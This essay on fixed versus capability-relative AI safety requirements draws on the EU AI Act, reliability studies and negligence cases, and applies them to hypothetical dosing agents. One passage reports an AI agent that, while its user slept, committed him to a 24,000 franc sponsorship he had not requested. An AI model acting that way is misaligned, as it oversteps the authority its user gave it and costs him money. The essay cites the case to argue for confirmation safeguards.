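# Should AI Safety Requirements Depend on What a System Can Do?

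## Fixed and capability-relative requirements: definitions and an example

A safety requirement is a rule that limits the risk an activity may create or prescribes precautions for those who carry it out. Speed limits and building codes are examples. Legislators, standards bodies and companies have based requirements for artificial intelligence (AI) on two different principles. Under one, the requirement depends on the situation in which people use a system. For example, every system that orders drugs in a hospital has to meet the same standard, regardless of who built it or how good it is. Under the other, the requirement depends on what the system can do, so two systems doing the same job may face different rules. People who write such rules disagree about which principle to follow. The choice is difficult partly because "capability" has more than one meaning, and because some rules that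 adjust to a system's abilities are more lenient toward a poorly designed system than a good one.

Let d be the deployment situation, meaning the task, the setting, the people exposed and the harm they could suffer. Let c be the system's capability and R the requirement. A fixed, or capability-independent, requirement has the form R(d), so any two systems in the same situation face the same requirement. A capability-relative requirement has the form R(d, c), so its strictness changes with the measured or presumed capability of the particular system. The definition includes presumed capability because regulators often use a proxy, such as the amount of computation used in training.

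A fixed requirement can still vary a great deal from place to place. *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants at a 2025 workshop of safety researchers agreed that the harm from an unsafe action depends on its context. A robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that does so in the home of someone who needs assistance. R(d) can therefore be lenient in the laboratory and strict in the home, provided that every robot in the home meets the same rule. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, similarly distinguishes capability, which belongs to the system, from permission, which depends on where the system works and whom it serves. For example, being able to administer medication does not give a machine permission to do so in a clinic.

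### Two things that "capability" can mean

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks something can perform and how competently it can perform them in specific conditions. This is a sensible general definition, but a safety rule has to distinguish two kinds of capability within it. Hazardous capability, h, is how much harm a system could cause, or help someone cause. Safety competence, s, is how reliably a system can avoid causing harm while doing its task. A model that could help design a pathogen has high hazardous capability even if it never makes a mistake. A dosing program that confuses milligrams with micrograms has low safety competence, and it may be able to do little else.

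With h and s separated, the relative requirement becomes R(d, h, s). A sensible rule can require more safeguards as h rises, because the system could do more damage, and fewer as s rises, because the system avoids damage more reliably. But a rule can also tolerate more harm from a system because the system is bad at avoiding it. The slogan "requirements should scale with capability" fits both the rule that is stricter on dangerous systems and the rule that is more lenient on incompetent ones, and this ambiguity seems to cause much of the confusion in this area.

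The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how companies can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, already draws a similar distinction. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the code directs companies to consider a model's propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate, as well as its capabilities. A summary by the law firm BCLP lists offensive cyber ability as a capability and "lack of performance reliability" as a propensity.

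Hazardous capability and safety competence also call for different tests. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines capabilities as what a system can do under ideal conditions, and propensities as what it tends to do in real deployment. Tests for hazardous capability need strong elicitation, which means trying hard to bring out the most a model can do, because a determined misuser will also try hard. For safety competence, testers need to know how often a system fails in ordinary work, and its best performance is a poor guide to that.

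There is some evidence that AI systems can become more capable without becoming equally dependable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, one of general assistant tasks and one of simulated customer service. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions and injected faults such as failed tool calls. Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over those 24 months, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The evidence is partial, however. Rule-breaking in the customer-service tasks is probably the study's closest measure of safety competence, and on that measure the newest models had improved markedly and each provider's most capable models did best. Two benchmarks cannot settle how often general ability and safety competence rise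 together, but the results suggest that a regulator should measure safety competence directly instead of inferring it from general ability.

### Outcomes and precautions

Requirements also differ in whether they specify an action or an outcome. The US National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of a 2018 report on high-hazard industries, calls these "means-based" and "ends-based" rules. A rule that a firm must install a particular type of valve is means-based. A rule that limits a factory's sulphur dioxide emissions is ends-based, and the factory may choose how to meet it. Some rules combine the two, such as a requirement that workers wear protective equipment (a means) that has passed a fire-resistance test (an end).

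For AI the corresponding terms here are precaution requirement and outcome requirement. A precaution requirement demands a stated precaution or level of care, whatever risk remains afterwards. An outcome requirement limits the risk that remains, whatever precautions people use to get there. That remaining risk is the residual risk. The AI Act contains an outcome requirement of this sort for systems it classes as high-risk. In the European Commission's text of *Article 9*, the residual risk of such a system must be one that is "judged to be acceptable", and developers must test against thresholds appropriate to the system's intended purpose. The thresholds follow the purpose, which is part of d. (These duties do not yet apply; the EU has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.)

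The same precaution can leave very different levels of risk in different systems. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) compared weak, mid-level and strong AI agents, first in a bare working context and then in a carefully engineered one. In the bare context, the weak agent produced defects in 98.44% of turns and the mid-level agent in 49.79%. The engineered context cut those figures to 52.13% and 0.54%, so the weak agent's defect rate went from about twice the mid-level agent's to almost a hundred times it. (The strong agent's rate in the engineered context was 0.84%, slightly worse than the mid-level agent's, though that difference rests on 14 defects against 9.) An authority that required only the engineered context would have held both agents to the same rule, but users of the weak one would still have faced defects in about half of its turns.

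### Two dosing agents in one hospital

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, two AI agents write drug-dosing orders in the same hospital for the same kinds of patient. Agent A writes 0.5 harmful orders per 10,000, and Agent B writes 8. They have the same access to the ordering system and could do the same damage with it, so they differ only in safety competence. The hospital's regulator sets an outcome limit of 1 harmful order reaching patients per 10,000.

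Agent A complies as it stands. Agent B does not, but the hospital can have pharmacists review its orders. If e is the number of harmful orders an agent writes per 10,000 and q is the share that reviewers catch, then e × (1 − q) reach patients. With a limit L, the hospital needs

e × (1 − q) ≤ L, or q ≥ 1 − L/e.

For B that comes to 1 − 1/8, so reviewers must catch at least 87.5% of the harmful orders. Pharmacists who catch 90% bring B down to 0.8, which is within the limit. The fixed limit is the same for both agents, but whoever runs the worse one has to do more to meet it.

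| Rule | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed outcome limit: 1 per 10,000 | Complies without review; 0.5 reach patients | Needs review; 0.8 reach patients at a 90% catch rate |
| Fixed precaution: the same pharmacist review for both | 0.05 reach patients | 0.8 reach patients |
| Each system's own best | 0.5 accepted | 8 accepted |

The rule in the bottom row is the worrying one because it requires only that B perform as well as B can. If B can do no better than 8, it complies with no pharmacist and sixteen times A's rate of harm. The problem is the choice of benchmark class, the group of people, firms or systems whose performance sets the requirement. Here that class contains only B. If it contained all dosing agents on the market and the best of them set the standard, the limit would be A's 0.5, and even B's reviewed orders would fail it.

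This example depends heavily on the 90% catch rate. Relying on human review is realistic, since Rabanser and colleagues describe it as a backstop that has let coding assistants spread despite imperfect reliability. But people also tend to rely on automated systems without checking them enough, which Bengio and colleagues list as automation bias. Only one of B's orders in 1,250 is harmful, and a pharmacist who has approved a thousand good ones in a row may read the next less closely. If the catch rate fell to 85%, 1.2 harmful orders per 10,000 would get through and B would be over the limit, so an outcome requirement holds only if someone keeps measuring the outcome.

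### Four places where capability can enter a rule

A system's capability can determine whom a rule covers, how strict its requirements are, where people may use the system, and what excuses a failure. These are separate choices, so a single law can base some of them on capability and not others.

The AI Act uses capability to decide which general-purpose models face extra duties. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, these duties apply to models with "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The Act's high-risk category instead depends on a system's intended purpose. According to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, adding human oversight does not take a system out of that category, since a reviewer does not change what the system is for. Capability can still affect this classification. The European Commission's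 *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a broadly marketed system as intended for high-risk uses if its provider has not consistently excluded them, particularly where the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and foreseeable.

Researchers disagree about whether coverage should depend on the model at all. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) argues that regulators should target use cases and impact, because model size and training computation are poor proxies for the harms of any given application. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which focuses on the most advanced models, favours safety measures proportional to capability. These positions conflict less than they appear to, because Wang and colleagues are concerned with harms that arise in a particular use, such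 as unfair hiring decisions, while a model that can help build a weapon is dangerous before anyone has decided how to use it.

Capability can also determine how much precaution a rule requires of the systems it covers. A capability threshold is a level of hazardous capability at which further safeguards are required, and several AI companies have built their safety policies around such levels. Experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold with different metrics, some triggering closer scrutiny and others a halt to development. If a system is below a threshold, its developer may make what *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls an "inability argument", that the system poses no unacceptable risk because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. This is a legitimate way to justify lighter requirements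 for a weaker system, and it concerns only h. Agent B's vendor could not use this argument, because overdosing a patient takes no great ability.

Capability can also determine where people may use a system. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* recommends a minimum capability level for high-risk deployments, based on the weak agent's results. This is a fixed requirement because the same minimum applies to every system in those deployments, even though only some systems meet it.

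Lastly, capability can matter as an excuse. After an accident, a developer may plead that the system could not have done better. An objective standard, as in negligence law, rules out this plea by comparing the defendant's conduct with that of a reasonable person, whatever the defendant's own abilities. Article 9 of the AI Act is less clear. It covers only risks that design, development or adequate technical information may "reasonably" mitigate, and it requires reducing them "in as far as technically feasible", which could mean feasible for this developer's system or feasible for anyone. If it means the former, B's vendor might have an excuse, but would still have to meet the separate requirement that residual risk be acceptable.

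### Who owes the duty

Neither dosing agent has legal obligations. The National Academies use "regulated entity" for the individual or organisation that must comply and that bears the consequences of failing to. The AI Act's two main regulated entities, as defined in the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, are the provider and the deployer. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. In the example, B's vendor is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a hospital could acquire a provider's obligations if it took a general-purpose system not classed as high-risk and changed its purpose to a high-risk one.

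The software B cannot do better than 8, but the people responsible for it may be able to. The vendor may be able to retrain it. The hospital can pay for pharmacists, buy A, or leave dosing to its doctors.

How a regulator divides the duty between B's vendor and the hospital can matter as much as how strict the duty is. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a game in which a regulator sets a minimum safety standard. A general-purpose developer then chooses how safe and how capable to make its technology, and specialists adapt it to particular uses. In the model, a weak standard that binds only the specialists can make the technology less safe, while suitable standards on both parties improve safety and performance together. This result is theoretical and does not draw on data from real regulators. If it is right, a lax limit on the hospital with no duty on B's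 vendor could be worse for patients than it appears.

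## Negligence law: the reasonable person and the reasonable AI

If one of Agent B's orders injures a patient, the patient can sue the vendor or the hospital for negligence. Negligence is the part of tort law (the law of compensation for private wrongs) that deals with carelessness. A claimant generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused an injury. Since the nineteenth century, judges have held, with a few exceptions, that people who cannot do better owe no less care than others. How this applies to AI is much less clear, because courts first have to decide whose conduct they are judging and whose to compare it with.

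### The hay rick

The leading case is the English decision *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837). Menlove had built a hay rick near the edge of his land in Shropshire, close to two cottages belonging to Vaughan. Badly stacked hay can ferment, heat up and catch fire by itself. Opinions about this rick differed, but over five weeks people repeatedly warned Menlove of the danger. He had insurance on his stock, and when someone advised him to take the rick down, he said "he would chance it". He did cut a kind of chimney through the hay, which may have made matters worse. The rick burst into flames, which spread to his barn and stables and then destroyed the cottages.

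The trial judge told the jury that Menlove had to act with the caution of a prudent man, and the jury found for Vaughan. Menlove's lawyers asked for a new trial. They argued that he should not be liable for lacking "the highest order of intelligence", so the jury should have considered only whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment. They added that prudence varies so much from person to person that "ordinary prudence" gives a jury no standard to apply. Chief Justice Tindal thought this variation was a reason to reject their test. He wrote that a duty based on each person's judgment would vary as much as the length of each person's foot, whereas juries had always been able to apply the prudent-man test.

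The case is a weaker test of real incapacity than its fame suggests, because Menlove understood the warnings well enough to decide to take the risk. One of the judges thought he was relying on his insurance. He might well have lost even under the test he proposed, but the court rejected that test, and courts in common-law countries have followed that ruling since.

Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., later a justice of the US Supreme Court, gave the classic defence of this rule in *The Common Law* (1881). He argued that courts cannot accurately measure each person's powers and limitations. He also argued that a man born hasty and awkward may deserve some allowance in the courts of heaven, but "his slips are no less troublesome to his neighbors" than careless ones. People who live close together need to be able to count on a certain average of conduct from each other.

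Holmes's practical reason is weaker for software than for people, because a vendor can run Agent B on the same ten thousand cases repeatedly, while nobody could put Menlove through the same summer again to see whether he was capable of better judgment. Holmes's point about the neighbours applies fully to AI, since an overdose harms a patient just as much if the software that ordered it could not have done better.

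### Learner drivers

In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held even a learner driver to the same objective standard as a qualified one. Mr Nettleship was giving driving lessons to a friend's wife, after checking that her insurance would cover him, when she hit a lamp-post and he was injured. Lord Denning said that a learner's "incompetent best" is no defence. Nettleship knew she was inexperienced, but that did not mean he had agreed to bear the risk, and his question about insurance suggested that he had not. The learner was liable for only half of his damages, as a later court noted in *Hinkson v Holder*.

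In Australia, under *Cook v Cook* (1986), a learner driver owed a supervising passenger only the care expected of an inexperienced driver. The High Court of Australia abandoned this rule in *Imbree v McNeilly* (2008). Paul Imbree had let Jesse McNeilly, who was sixteen and had no learner's permit, drive a four-wheel-drive car on a gravel road in the Northern Territory. McNeilly swerved around a piece of tyre, did not brake when Imbree shouted to him to do so, then turned back sharply and accelerated. The car rolled, and Imbree was left tetraplegic.

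Chief Justice Gleeson pointed out that the four lower-court judges who applied the inexperienced-driver standard to these facts reached four different results. The trial judge found McNeilly negligent and cut Imbree's damages by 30% for Imbree's share of the fault. On appeal, one judge put that share at half and another at two-thirds, while the third found that McNeilly had not been negligent for a driver with his limited skills. This is some evidence that tailored standards are hard to apply, but weaker evidence than Gleeson suggested. Judges can disagree about how to divide blame under any standard, and only the third appeal judge's result clearly came from the allowance for inexperience.

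Gleeson's other arguments seem stronger. Inexperience affects a driver's ability, but so do age, health, alertness, temper and drink, and he saw no principled reason to single it out. He also tied the required care to the harm a car can do. In the terms used above, he derived the standard from the deployment situation and the hazard, not the driver's competence. He noted too that if an activity needs skill to be safe, taking it up without the skill can itself be negligent. Nobody argued that McNeilly was too incompetent to drive at all, but one could easily argue that a hospital is negligent if it lets Agent B write orders unsupervised.

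People who lack skill can still meet the fixed standard by getting help. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1986), a junior doctor had put a catheter into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery, which made the baby's oxygen readings wrong. The English Court of Appeal refused to lower the standard for his inexperience, but it cleared him because he had asked a more senior doctor to check his work, and that doctor had missed the mistake. The pharmacists who review Agent B's orders provide the same kind of check.

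According to i-law's *Road traffic accidents and contributory negligence* (2026), the English High Court extended the *Nettleship* principle in *Haines v Talbott* (2026), so inexperience does not excuse bad car maintenance any more than it excuses bad driving. A young driver had badly overfilled her engine with oil, and her car lost power and stopped on a main road in a cloud of smoke. Another driver ran into it. The court found him negligent but also held her 30% responsible, as Solicitors Journal's report *Haines v Talbott* recounts.

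Courts are usually said to tailor the duty to the act and ignore the actor. A Singapore court took this approach when it held a trainee naval officer to a qualified officer's standard after a collision that killed four of her crew. The approach has a weak point, because someone must first define the act. In a commentary on the Australian case, *Imbree v. McNeilly*, the legal scholar Yihan Goh (2009) observed that a court could describe a learner as engaged in "amateurish driving", a separate activity with its own uniform and lower standard. English law has done something similar for home repairs. In *Wells v Cooper* (1958), a householder who had fitted a door handle had to show the skill of a reasonably competent amateur carpenter, not that of a professional.

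The same thing could happen with R(d), the fixed requirement defined earlier. Agents A and B face the same standard if d is "ordering drugs for hospital patients". But if a regulator or a court describes d as "ordering drugs with an early-generation AI assistant", the description includes B's weakness, and the requirement becomes lenient while still looking fixed. Goh concluded that courts should admit that they draw these categories on policy grounds. For AI, the safest policy is probably to describe the activity by what the patient is exposed to, without mentioning the technology.

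### Children, disability and unusual skill

American law states its exceptions more systematically. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, practising lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of the common law called Restatements. The relevant volume of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, published in 2010, covers the actor's characteristics in sections 10 to 12.

Section 10 compares a child with a reasonably careful person of the same age, intelligence and experience, and treats children under five as incapable of negligence. This is a true capability-relative requirement, because it falls as competence falls. But a child who takes up a dangerous activity that adults normally do has to meet the adult standard. In *Dellwo v. Pearson* (1961), for example, the Minnesota Supreme Court applied that standard to a twelve-year-old driving a motorboat. So the law tolerates low competence in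 children when the possible harm is small, but not when they control something powerful. Other people can also usually see that a child is a child and keep their distance, whereas a patient has no such warning that B wrote the order.

Under section 11, courts compare a person who has a physical disability with a reasonably careful person who has the same disability. The disability changes which precautions make sense and can add to them. A reasonably careful blind person, for example, uses a cane or some other aid when walking and does not drive. Under the same section, a driver who loses consciousness from illness is negligent only if he could reasonably have foreseen the incapacity. Someone who has had several seizures therefore cannot claim that the next one was unforeseeable, and a company that knows its model fails erratically is in much the same position.

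Section 11 makes no allowance for mental disability in adults. The law was less clear in 1934, when the first Restatement stated its reasonable-man rule for anyone who was not "a child or an insane person", as Rane (2024) notes in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*. Of all the exceptions and refusals, the refusal to allow for mental disability is closest to Menlove's plea and Agent B's, because it concerns poor judgment in someone who is otherwise free to act. Rane draws the parallel with *Vaughan v. Menlove* and argues that a pattern of erratic behaviour should not excuse a model or the people who run it.

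Under section 12, by contrast, a court deciding whether someone was reasonably careful takes into account any skill or knowledge that person has beyond that of most people. A doctor who happens to know that a patient's combination of drugs is dangerous cannot use the defense that colleagues would not have known. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, writes that the law judges racing drivers and newly licensed teenagers alike. That is right about the teenager but a little too simple for the racing driver, whose extra skill counts under section 12.

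Together, these sections set a minimum standard for adults that courts seldom lower for a person's weaknesses but can raise for their strengths. If courts applied them unchanged to AI, Agent B would have to meet the ordinary standard, while Agent A might have to meet a higher one because it could detect dangers that most doctors would miss. The worse system would then have the lighter duty, and economists have asked how such tailoring affects the incentive to improve. This is a mild form of the problem, though, because B's duty never falls below the minimum.

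### The tugs without radios

The reasonable person standard can require more care than people in a trade usually take. In March 1928 a gale off New Jersey sank two coal barges that two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing to New York. Neither tug had a working radio receiver. Other tugs in the area had picked up the weather warnings and taken shelter. Most tug companies did not supply radios, so the tugs' owner could argue that it had followed common practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand of the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held the owner liable anyway. Receivers were cheap, effective and easy to get, and Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device.

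Hand's reasoning matters for any benchmark class, because being typical of an industry is no defence if the whole industry builds systems like Agent B. But Hand relied on a precaution that any tug owner could have bought, so he did not make the most advanced firm the standard. Choi similarly argues that AI developers cannot defend themselves by following the standards of a lagging industry, but that courts would not expect them to use cutting-edge research not yet well established in practice.

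American courts still treat standards this way. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed reported decisions on technologies from railways to digital platforms. They found that compliance with a standard almost never decided a case for the defendant, and that non-compliance alone rarely decided one against them. Courts mostly used standards as evidence, for example of what engineers knew at the time or what was feasible. Hurwitz and Lu acknowledge that their sample was fairly small, but the pattern held across different industries. They expect judges to be at least as cautious with AI standards, which organisations are writing before there is much experience of accidents. The EU's AI Act gives standards more weight. Under the Act, a high-risk system is presumed to meet the requirements if it conforms to harmonised standards that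 cover them.

### Whom to compare an AI with

A court that asks whether "the AI" was reasonable is in effect asking whether a company should pay for what the AI did. Several scholars think the question is still useful, and they disagree mainly about which class to compare the AI with.

The most familiar candidate for the benchmark is a human doing the same job. *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) gives examples of this approach. Ryan Abbott would have tort law treat an AI like a person and look at its act, not its design. Mark Geistfeld would excuse the maker of an autonomous vehicle that was at least twice as safe as human drivers. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also refers to careful and competent human drivers. Rane supports a human benchmark too, but notes that a reasonable person is not an average one, since average people sometimes text while driving. She wants courts and researchers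 to consider the kinds of mistakes an AI makes as well as the number, because people can more easily anticipate and work around mistakes that a person might make.

Suppose that doctors in the dosing example write 5 harmful orders per 10,000. (This and the other rates below are invented.) Under a simple comparison with doctors, Agent B fails at 8 and Agent A passes at 0.5. If courts applied Geistfeld's factor of two to dosing, the limit would be 2.5. In either version, a weak design does not lower the duty, because the benchmark does not depend on B's own performance. The drawback is that a new agent with 4.9 harmful orders per 10,000 would pass the simple comparison however many better agents were on the market.

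That suggests comparing algorithms with each other. Bryant Walker Smith expects product liability cases about automated driving to depend on whether either a human driver or a comparable automated system could have done better. Karni Chagal-Feferkorn, in *How Can I Tell if My Algorithm Was Reasonable?* (2021), proposes a "reasonable algorithm" standard that accounts for the differences between human and algorithmic decisions. Whether a weak design lowers the duty here depends on which algorithms count as comparable. B fails if a court compares it with A, but may look normal if the court compares it only with cheap agents of the same generation. In many fields, there are also too few systems to compare.

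Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, combines the two. He regards the human benchmark as too low, because AI can and should outperform people at many tasks, and the purely algorithmic one as often unworkable. Under his rule, an algorithm is negligent if it causes injury more often than the combined rate for everyone engaged in the same type of conduct, human and AI together. If a is the share of the work that AI systems do, p the injury rate for people and m the average rate for AI systems, the benchmark is

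(1 − a) × p + a × m.

Suppose a country's hospitals need a million dosing orders a year, and a third system, Agent C, enters the market. Doctors write 5 harmful orders per 10,000, A writes 0.5, B writes 8 and C writes 3. At first doctors write 900,000 of the orders, A writes 60,000, and B and C write 20,000 each, so the average is 4.75 harmful orders per 10,000. With that average as the benchmark, B is negligent and C is not. Some years later B has left the market, and doctors write 400,000 orders, A writes 500,000 and C writes 100,000. The average has fallen to 2.55, so C is now above the benchmark even though its error rate hasn't changed. Later still, doctors write 100,000 orders and A writes the rest, which lowers the average to 0.95.

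| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of orders written by AI | 10% | 60% | 90% |
| Benchmark, harmful orders per 10,000 | 4.75 | 2.55 | 0.95 |
| Agent A (0.5) | Not negligent | Not negligent | Not negligent |
| Agent C (3) | Not negligent | Negligent | Would be negligent |
| Agent B (8) | Negligent | Would be negligent | Would be negligent |

The benchmark tightens as AI systems do more of the work, provided they are safer than people on average, and it tightens further as they improve. If A's vendor halved its error rate in the late period, the benchmark would fall from 0.95 to 0.725. This is attractive because no regulator has to keep revising a number.

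A weak design lowers the duty slightly under this rule, because each system's record is included in the combined rate. In the early period, B raises the benchmark from about 4.68 to 4.75, which is not enough to help B. The effect is larger if weak systems spread before anyone sues. If doctors wrote half of the orders, B wrote 40% and a new Agent D with a rate of 6 wrote the remaining 10%, the benchmark would be 6.3, and D would escape liability despite being worse than the doctors. If B replaced everybody, the combined rate would be B's own rate, so B could not exceed it. This is the "each system's own best" rule from the earlier table, and courts could avoid it by keeping a historical human rate as a minimum standard.

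Diamantis also expects the rule to encourage firms to release every algorithm that makes people safer overall, and no others. This seems too strong, because the effect of a release depends on whose work the system takes over. In the middle period, C is negligent even though there would be two fewer harmful orders for every 10,000 it took over from doctors. An agent with a rate of 2 would pass, but if it took over orders from A, there would be 1.5 more harmful orders per 10,000. The rule probably gives firms the right incentive most of the time, but it does not track total harm exactly.

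Diamantis's proposal also turns negligence into an outcome requirement. A court would need a reliable injury rate, whereas it ordinarily asks which precaution the defendant should have taken. The agent's patients would have to be comparable to the doctors' patients, since doctors may keep the difficult cases. Rare harms also take a long time to count. At the doctors' rate, an agent that had written only 2,000 orders would have produced about one harmful order, so a single harmful order could not show whether it was better or worse than the doctors.

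### When a system could not have seen the danger

Negligence covers only harm that was reasonably foreseeable, which is another way a system's weakness could lower the duty. Andrew Selbst described part of the problem in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020). A doctor who relies on an AI tool often cannot tell which of its outputs are wrong, so a court may find that the doctor could not have foreseen the injury. Users can therefore escape liability more easily when their tools are harder to understand. Selbst presented this as a threat to injured people, not as a rule to adopt.

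The difficulty is greater if courts look for foresight in the system itself. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts examine three observable features of an AI system as evidence: its pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its "predictive processing" for foresight, and its safety architecture for a standard of care. They aim to trace responsibility through the system to the developers, deployers and users whose choices shaped it, without making AI a legal person.

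Suppose that Agent A receives patients' blood test results and Agent B does not, because B's designers left out that connection to save money. Each agent orders a normal dose for a patient with failing kidneys, for whom that dose is dangerous. Only A had the information needed to predict the harm. If a court judged foreseeability by what the particular system could process, A's vendor would be liable, while B's vendor would have an excuse because it had built a worse product. This excuse resembles Menlove's plea to be judged by his own intelligence, except that B's vendor created the limitation it relies on.

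Mukherjee and Chang's proposal does not have to lead to this result. Their third feature, the safety architecture, would count the missing connection against B's vendor, and they want courts to look past the system to human choices. But the protection depends on how a court uses B's inability to detect the risk. A court that treats it as evidence of what the designers neglected would leave the duty unchanged, while one that treats it as the limit of what anyone could have foreseen would lower the duty for a worse design.

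A simpler way to block the excuse is to define foreseeable harm more broadly. A vendor of dosing software can know that some patients will get a wrong dose, and that kidney disease is a common reason, without knowing which patients. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, discusses an argument of this kind, that failures of AI systems are foreseeable as a class even when the individual failure is not. Yao accepts that this helps to establish a duty, but doubts that a court could use it to divide the fault between a user and a developer. California has barred the crudest version of the excuse through AB 316, which, as Yao explains, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a standalone defence.

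Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers, with four elements: checking that the agent stays within its constraints, being open about what it does not know, confirming steps with the user while it runs, and keeping logs that investigators can use afterwards. One of Yao's cases shows why confirmation matters. A man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. An agent might be too limited to understand that a sponsorship is different from a meeting, but its developer could still have made it ask before committing money. The developer owes these precautions whatever the agent's ability, and a less capable agent might require more work, since it probably needs to stop and ask more often.

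### Judging the developer instead

Other scholars prefer not to ask whether an AI behaved reasonably. Choi objects that focusing on the technology draws attention away from the people who design, test and maintain it. He would ask whether those people took reasonable care, and he would hold everyone who builds models to the same standard, from unpaid hobbyists to paid experts. A developer could not plead ignorance of a commonly used technique. Choi is also unpersuaded by the argument that an AI's unpredictable behaviour breaks the chain of causation between the developer and the injury, because releasing a volatile system without proper controls is itself the careless act.

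Under this approach, a weak design or a developer's ignorance of its own system is evidence of a breach and does not lower the developer's duty. If a careful vendor would have tested an AI dosing agent on patients with kidney disease, a vendor that skipped the test should not benefit from not knowing the result. But an injured patient still has to prove what the test would have shown, and the vendor holds most of the evidence.

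Choi is less sure that "reasonable care" means anything definite for AI work, because software developers have argued for decades about which practices are safe without much agreement. He therefore considers a different standard, customary care, which courts apply to doctors and lawyers. A professional meets it by following an established practice in the field, even one that most colleagues reject. Choi argues that this standard may suit AI while methods are changing quickly, and that it would still rule out obviously unacceptable practices.

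Customary care is the one proposal here that could lower the duty for a whole group of poor designs. Learned Hand refused to let tug owners set their own standard by custom, but customary care would largely let AI developers do so. A single vendor could not excuse B by saying it had done its best. But if a recognised group of developers released dosing agents without testing them on patients with kidney disease, each might defend itself by citing the others' practice. Long training, licensing and professional discipline keep medicine's customs respectable, and AI development has much less of these. Choi does not recommend customary care in every case. In *AI Malpractice* he favours strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness) for now, because he thinks society does not yet depend on AI as it depends on medicine. Later, he would use the professional standard where experts cannot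 agree and ordinary reasonable care where they can.

Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), are more confident about existing law. They argue that the "black box" problem, the difficulty of finding out why an AI did what it did, matters less than people think. A court can judge whether the defendant acted reasonably, or whether a product was defectively designed, without knowing anything like the AI's state of mind. They think the harder choice is between one liability rule for all AI and several. Tort law has moved over the centuries from many special rules toward a nearly uniform standard of care. They would partly reverse this for AI by applying negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation in different settings.

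Varying the rule in this way need not favour weak systems. Abraham and Sharkey would vary it by application and type of harm, which are both part of the deployment situation, so two dosing agents in one hospital would fall under the same rule. But Goh's warning still applies, because a vendor would have good reason to argue that its product belonged in the category with the lightest rule.

B's vendor can also contest causation, even if the court judges its conduct by an objective standard. A patient has to show that reasonable care would have prevented the injury. If the patient alleges a careless failure to test or retrain B, the vendor may reply that B would have made the same mistake anyway, because nothing available would have improved it. This applies the "could not do better" plea to causation, and it might succeed. The patient's better claim is that the vendor should not have sold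 B for unsupervised use, or that the hospital should not have used it that way. B's limitations support this claim, because the less anyone could do to improve B, the more careless it was to let it write orders without a pharmacist.

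## Can a requirement bind a system that cannot meet it?

Courts mostly refuse to excuse people who could not have done better. Anyone who thinks this unjust can appeal to an old principle in moral philosophy, that "ought implies can". Under this principle, nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do. A person who cannot swim, for example, has no duty to swim out to someone who is drowning. A vendor could use the principle to argue that a fixed standard does not apply to a system like Agent B:

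1. A duty binds only those who are able to fulfil it.
2. Some systems cannot reach the fixed standard.
3. Therefore, the fixed standard does not bind those systems.

Even if this argument is sound, it does not by itself help B's vendor. B is software and has no duties, so there are none to release it from. The vendor also has to claim that the people who supply or use a system owe patients no more than the system can deliver. That claim is the least plausible part of the case, but the two numbered premises are partly right and harder to dismiss.

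### Does a duty require the ability to fulfil it?

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart made an influential case for something like the first premise in a 1961 essay on criminal negligence. He argued that the law should punish people only if they had "the normal capacities, physical and mental, for doing what the law requires" and a fair opportunity to use them. Greenberg explains in *But What Does that Say About Me?* how Hart applied this to carelessness. Someone who breaks a vase may say that he just didn't think. People usually reply that he should have thought, which is fair if he was able to. But if his memory was defective, or he could not tell a dangerous situation from a harmless one, he could not have helped it.

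Some scholars would extend this reasoning from punishment to compensation. Rachlinski (2003), in *Misunderstanding Ability, Misallocating Responsibility*, argues that a subjective standard fits the aims of tort law better than an objective one. He complains that the law compares ordinary people with an "idealized superhero" and so finds fault where there is none (quoted in Ben-Shahar and Porat, *Personalizing Negligence Law*, 2016). The complaint is reasonable, because even careful people have lapses that the law's "reasonable person" never has. Lon Fuller, in *The Morality of Law* (1964), also counted rules that demand the impossible among the ways a legal system can fail, because such rules cannot guide anyone.

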